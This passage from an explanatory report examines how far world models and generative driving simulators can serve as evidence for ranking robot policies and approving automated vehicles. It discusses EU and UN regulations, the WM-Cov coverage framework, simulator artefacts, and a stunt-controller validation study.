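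Zhang and colleagues prove their positive result for systems with linear underlying dynamics whose full state is visible to the camera, so it does not guarantee that a video model will learn correctly from varied actions. The negative point holds in any system, as it did for the two robots that fitted the same measurements. Zhu and colleagues show that leaving actions untried can even make it impossible to tell why a robot failed. If a robot always takes the same action and does badly, its recordings cannot show whether a better model would have led it to a better action.

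Demonstrations by skilled operators are likely to have this weakness, because a good operator rarely fumbles or does nothing. Laboratories can add recordings of imperfect policies, or vary the actions during data collection if that is safe. Quevedo and colleagues added OpenVLA's own runs to their training data. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes both human demonstrations and runs by robot policies. It reports more than 324,000 evaluation runs with seven world models, in which the mix of training data and the representation of actions both affected how reliably a model evaluated policies.

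### Choosing when to use the real robot

A high rank correlation is good evidence that a simulator can correctly rank policies similar to those in the original study, but weaker evidence that it can rank a new kind of policy. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

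The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If their success rates range from 10% to 90%, a model can have a high correlation and still fail to distinguish the best two. In the Veo study, all the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, and the differences between them were harder to predict. With 40 real trials, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so if the model and the real trials rank two similar policies differently, the cause may be sampling error in the real trials.

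A laboratory can reasonably use a world model to discard obviously poor versions of a policy during development and to look for failures worth reproducing. To claim how often the chosen policy succeeds, it needs fresh real trials run after the choice, because the trials used to choose a winner tend to overstate its success rate. If the laboratory then trains the policy further in the model, it has to test the policy again, because the earlier results no longer apply.

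Real trials of only the shortlisted policies also don't show whether the model's ranking excluded a better one. Ariq and Ahmad accept the claim that a policy is the best in the whole pool only if real results rule out every other candidate.

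## Driving simulation: which generated scenarios count as evidence

Developers of self-driving cars also test their software in generative simulators. Given a written prompt, such a simulator can produce a rainy night or a closed lane, with traffic that reacts to the car. Some of its mistakes look like crashes. Before counting a run as evidence, a tester has to check that the simulator produced the requested conditions and that the car, not the simulator, caused any failure.

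### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its definition of the ODD includes limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A shuttle's ODD might be the streets of one town centre, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h, without snow.

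People write the ODD as a list rather than compute it from the car's behaviour, so it can include states the car never reaches and leave out states it does reach. The shuttle's ODD includes driving at 30 km/h one metre behind a bus, which the shuttle never does if it always keeps its distance. If snow starts during a trip, the shuttle is outside its ODD and has to stop safely. Testers may bring a car to the limits of its ODD to check that it stops safely.

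An ODD, like the validation envelope of a flight simulator, leaves most of the state unspecified. "Daylight, dry, 30 km/h" can describe an empty street or the last second before a crash. A tester who has driven the shuttle once in each permitted kind of weather has covered all the weather conditions but only a few of the possible states.

A narrow ODD makes it easier to write specific tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Testers place a small object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just past the foot of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. The test can therefore show that the car misses an object of that size, but not that the manufacturer set the size too large.

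### Traffic that reacts to the tested car

Even within one operational design domain (ODD), the states a test covers depend on the driving planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Suppose the car is waiting to join a road, and another car is approaching from behind. A cautious planner lets it pass without conflict. An assertive planner pulls out when the other car is 20 metres back and closing at 5 metres per second, so they will collide in 4 seconds unless one of them changes speed.

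In a replay of recorded traffic, the other car keeps to its recorded path and hits the tested car. A human driver would probably have braked, so the crash is weak evidence against the tested car's planner. The regulation's term for this is open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the simulated driver reacts to the tested car, but if it brakes more readily than real drivers do, the simulation will miss crashes that the planner would cause on the road.

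Cui and colleagues therefore describe a test as a scenario family, not a fixed scene:

F(q) = {m, ρ, x₀, e, π_bg, p, Z}

Here q is what the tester wants to examine, such as an unprotected left turn. The family consists of a map m, a route ρ, a starting state x₀, the environment e, a policy π_bg for the other traffic, a prompt p and a distribution Z of random variations. The planner under test is not part of the family, so the tester has to run the family again for each new planner and may get different trajectories.

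### What EU law requires of a simulator

Under the 2022 regulation, a manufacturer can use simulation as part of its case for approval, but not as the whole case. It must also show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers how the manufacturer manages its simulation software and trains the people who use it, as well as the following technical points:

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to provide |
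|---|---|
| Scope | How it will use the simulator, and the validation scenarios with the limits of their parameters |
| Data | Evidence that the validation data cover the functions it wants to simulate |
| Verification | Checks for programming faults and numerical errors, and an analysis of which inputs matter most |
| Validation | A comparison of simulated and real measurements |
| Uncertainty | An estimate of the error in the results, with safety margins where needed |

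The manufacturer may validate models of individual parts, such as the radar or the brakes, or the complete simulated car in its surroundings. For example, it can compare how often the real and simulated sensors detect an object, or when the real and simulated cars start to brake. The assessment sets the range of conditions within which the manufacturer may use the simulator to support approval.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the scenarios in which a simulator must match physical tests and how closely it must match them, and must justify that tolerance for the intended use. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own. The FAA, by contrast, publishes the tolerances for flight simulators. A single tolerance would be hard to set for every kind of driving simulator, but without one, approval depends heavily on how critically the authority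 reads the manufacturer's justification.

The regulation does list physical tests for the car itself, and the authority must conduct or witness those within the car's ODD. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. The car must also keep its lane for at least five minutes while another vehicle drives close beside it. These tests can expose an error present in both the simulator and the manufacturer's expectations, but only in the listed situations.

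The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This requirement seems impossible to meet from data alone because, as the proof with two robots showed, any finite set of measurements also fits a system that behaves differently somewhere else. The manufacturer needs a further argument, for instance that the physics of braking is the same at 40 km/h as at the tested speeds of 30 and 50. Such an argument is much weaker for pedestrian behaviour.

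The 2026 amendment left these credibility rules unchanged.

### The UN regulation

A United Nations regulation will cover automated driving in many more countries. The UN forum for vehicle standards approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty of draft Regulation No. 185, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027.

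The draft relies less on fixed tests than the EU rules do. In March, Japan's representative explained that the draft depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument that the car is safe enough. A parallel set of global rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety case as well as simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Under both the draft and the global rules, assessors will have to judge how well simulated runs support the safety case, which is harder than checking a result against a limit.

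The drafters also had to decide what the car might encounter. The draft describes animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. In May, experts considered whether to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car should then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision on animals.

Work on the testing rules continues. The documents GlobalAutoRegs lists for an October 2026 meeting include a European Commission outlook on credibility and testing, and a British paper on requirements that have no matching assessment. Japan proposed studying whether driving systems that consist of a single AI model need their own rules, because their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce.

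### Requested, realised and valid coverage

A prompt for a rainy night does not guarantee a rainy night. WM-Cov, the framework that Cui and colleagues propose, therefore counts conditions at three stages. It sorts them into bins, such as "rain at night". Ω_req is the set of bins the tester requests, Ω_real the set that occurs in the runs, and Ω_valid the set supported by plausible runs that are neither duplicates nor simulator errors. With |Ω| for the number of bins in a set, the three measures are:

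- Requested to realised: |Ω_real ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|
- Realised to valid: |Ω_valid| / |Ω_real|
- Valid coverage: |Ω_valid ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|

Suppose a tester requests ten bins: clear, cloudy, rain, fog and snow, each by day and by night. The simulator never produces snow, so it realises only eight of them (80%). Some of its night runs come out at dusk, which adds two bins that nobody requested, rain at dusk and fog at dusk. Reviewers find valid evidence in six of the requested bins and one of the dusk bins. Of the ten bins that occurred, seven (70%) are therefore valid. Valid coverage, the share of requested bins with valid evidence, is 6/10, or 60%, whereas counting only prompts would give 100%.

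Coverage is a poor measure of how often the car fails, even when every counted run is valid. A bin counts as covered whether it contains one valid run or a thousand, and after a single run without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for such runs is at most 95%.

The stopping rule addresses this with a condition on the estimated failure probability. A campaign may stop when, over the last w runs,

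ΔC_valid < ε_c, ΔF_valid < ε_f and width(p̂_fail) < ε_p.

ΔC_valid is the growth in valid coverage, ΔF_valid is the number of new kinds of valid failure, and p̂_fail is the estimated failure probability with its uncertainty interval. The tester chooses the three limits. The share of simulator errors must also be low, and no required bin may have an unresolved gap. The campaign in the example would therefore have to continue, because snow is missing.

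Meeting the condition on the interval can require many runs. If 5% of runs fail, an interval two percentage points wide takes about 1,800 independent runs at 95% confidence. In a demonstration on a synthetic collection of runs, Cui and colleagues stopped after 66. The stopping rule they describe for it uses coverage, new failures and simulator errors, but not the width of the interval. At the same failure rate, 66 runs would give an interval about ten points wide.

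### When a generated failure is the simulator's fault

An artefact is an outcome that comes from the simulator and would not happen on a road. In the merging example, the crash in the replay is an artefact if any real driver would have braked. A world model may also make a pedestrian appear from nowhere, as the Veo simulator did with an object on a table. Cui and colleagues give the example of a car that makes an emergency stop because a road on the simulator's map is not connected to the next one.

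One study examined 1,219 dangerous events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator. It classed 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid but less serious events and 690, or 57%, as artefacts. The events were 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking. These totals suggest that every collision counted as valid and that every artefact was a case of hard braking. The study is therefore good evidence that artefacts can outnumber valid failures, but it does not show how common false collisions are.

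The researchers then compared ways of picking 100 of these events as evidence:

| Selection method | Valid failures | Artefacts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 55 | 24% |
| Broadest coverage | 17 | 58 | 24% |
| Highest risk | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 23% |

Choosing scenarios for coverage alone let in artefacts at about the same rate as in the whole pool. WM-Cov avoided them and kept nearly the same coverage. But its score subtracts a penalty for events already marked as likely artefacts, so this result mostly shows that the penalty works, and it depends on the labels being right. When the authors reviewed 141 cases, their judgements matched the labels exactly in only 41%, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. They matched completely on which cases were artefacts, though an independent reviewer's might not have.

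Selection also inflates the measured failure rate. Valid failures made up 19% of the pool but 99% of what WM-Cov selected, so a tester needs to estimate p̂_fail for the stopping rule from runs that were not selected for danger.

The simulator can also make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe, as some world models did when they showed failed robot actions as successes. A pool of only dangerous events cannot reveal this error. For approval, this is the more serious error, because nobody has a reason to investigate a run in which nothing happened.

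### Which requests the simulator completed

Cui and colleagues also tested their accounting on DriveArena, a simulator in which one program moves the traffic, a second generates the camera images and a driving planner responds to them. They used two planners (UniAD and VAD), two run lengths (5 and 7.5 seconds) and six prompts, including fog at dawn and a closed lane. They made 15 requests for each combination of planner, run length and prompt, or 360 in all, and then 80 more on different routes with two of the prompts.

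| Planner and length of run | Fully realised, first set | Fully realised, second set |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, 5 seconds | 84 of 90 | 18 of 20 |
| UniAD, 7.5 seconds | 58 of 90 | 18 of 20 |
| VAD, 5 seconds | 90 of 90 | 20 of 20 |
| VAD, 7.5 seconds | 72 of 90 | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 304 of 360 (84%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |

The other requests produced partial records. The largest gap came from the 15 requests for 7.5-second UniAD runs under cloudy skies, where the planner never responded. Excluding those requests, UniAD completed 77% of its longer runs, close to VAD's 80%. The fault did not recur on the second set of routes, which included the same prompt.

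A run counts as fully realised if the whole chain of programs completed it, whether or not the car drove safely. The researchers did not separately check how well the images matched the requested conditions, and they warn against using the totals to rank the planners' safety. The differences come from the simulation software, so the experiment does not show how far two planners would push the same traffic into different states.

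### What flat coverage leaves out

When coverage stops growing, the simulator may have produced everything in the scenario family, or it may be unable to produce the rest. The same ambiguity arose on the cart's track. WM-Cov can detect a missing condition only if that condition has its own bin, as snow does in the example, so it misses conditions that nobody listed or that were grouped with others in a larger bin.

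Suppose the simulator cannot generate a child running out from between parked cars. Adults on crossings still fill the bin for pedestrians in daylight, so valid coverage reaches 100%, and the other conditions of the stopping rule can all hold too. More runs will never produce the child, and the bound from clean runs applies only to the traffic that the simulator generates.

Evidence about such gaps has to come from outside the simulator. The physical tests in the EU regulation provide some, since they include pedestrians crossing the lane in the presence of other objects, such as a ball. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and show every year that the car's record on the road is consistent with the earlier safety assessment. These reports cover states the car actually reaches, but a missing scenario appears in them only after a car has met it.

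### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

Testers can also vary the physical conditions without a generative model. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did this in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* for a controller that performs J-turns, in which a car reverses, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. This manoeuvre might one day help a car avoid a crash when braking is not enough. The controller was trained on simulated dry asphalt from one starting condition, with a reported success rate of 90.11%.

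The researchers ran 1,152 trials in the driving simulator CARLA, combining four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, and twelve settings for when the controller switches phases. They also varied the lighting and the length of the run after the turn, which made almost no difference. A trial passed if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees and had nearly stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed over. Only 215 trials met the turning requirement, and 195, or 16.9% of all trials, met both.

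The fall from 90.11% to 16.9% overstates the effect of new road conditions. Six of the controller's twelve switching settings never worked, so half of the trials had no chance of success. With the other six settings, a quarter of the trials began 0.5 seconds after the simulator placed the car on the road. All of these failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car does not drop onto the road before a manoeuvre, so these failures look like artefacts of the simulation.

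If we exclude the short wait and keep the four best settings, the controller succeeded in 181 of 288 trials, or about 63%. This figure is biased upward because we chose the settings after seeing the results, yet it is still well below 90.11%. Part of the remaining drop comes from the fog trials, only 4.9% of which succeeded. The car was already rolling at the start of those trials, so the fog may not have caused the failures.

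The results also depended on the pass criterion. The built-in score in the researchers' test software accepted a final heading within 25 degrees of the target, even if the car reached it after the controller had handed over. By that score, the best setting succeeded 54.2% of the time. By the stricter criterion it never succeeded, because the car stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way. The built-in score also rejected 73 acceptable trials solely because of collision signals that were artefacts of the simulator resetting the scene.

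Chandra Shekar and colleagues also checked how many of the trials a tester could skip. A search that began with extreme values and then followed the border between success and failure needed 631 trials. It used every value of every parameter, so its coverage was 100% by one common measure. But that measure does not account for combinations of parameters, and the search never tried one of the twelve combinations of switching settings and missed two others that occasionally worked.

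Finally, the researchers performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in a car park, at a low speed where the simulator predicted success.

| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Accepted simulated trials, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of turn | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
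| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

Both real turns passed the test for heading. The lower rates of turn are largely due to lower speed, but speed cannot explain the last two rows. The simulated car leaned less than the real one, although its greater sideways acceleration should have made it lean more. With the simulator's own friction value of 0.9, tyres on dry asphalt can provide only about 8.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, roughly half the simulated average. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

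The simulator therefore seems usable for predicting the car's heading in slow turns, but not the forces on it. Even the evidence for heading is thin, because two successes rule out only a failure rate above 78% in such turns, with 95% confidence. The researchers have not yet driven the real car in the conditions where the simulator predicted failure, so nobody knows how many of the 957 rejected trials would also have failed on a road.
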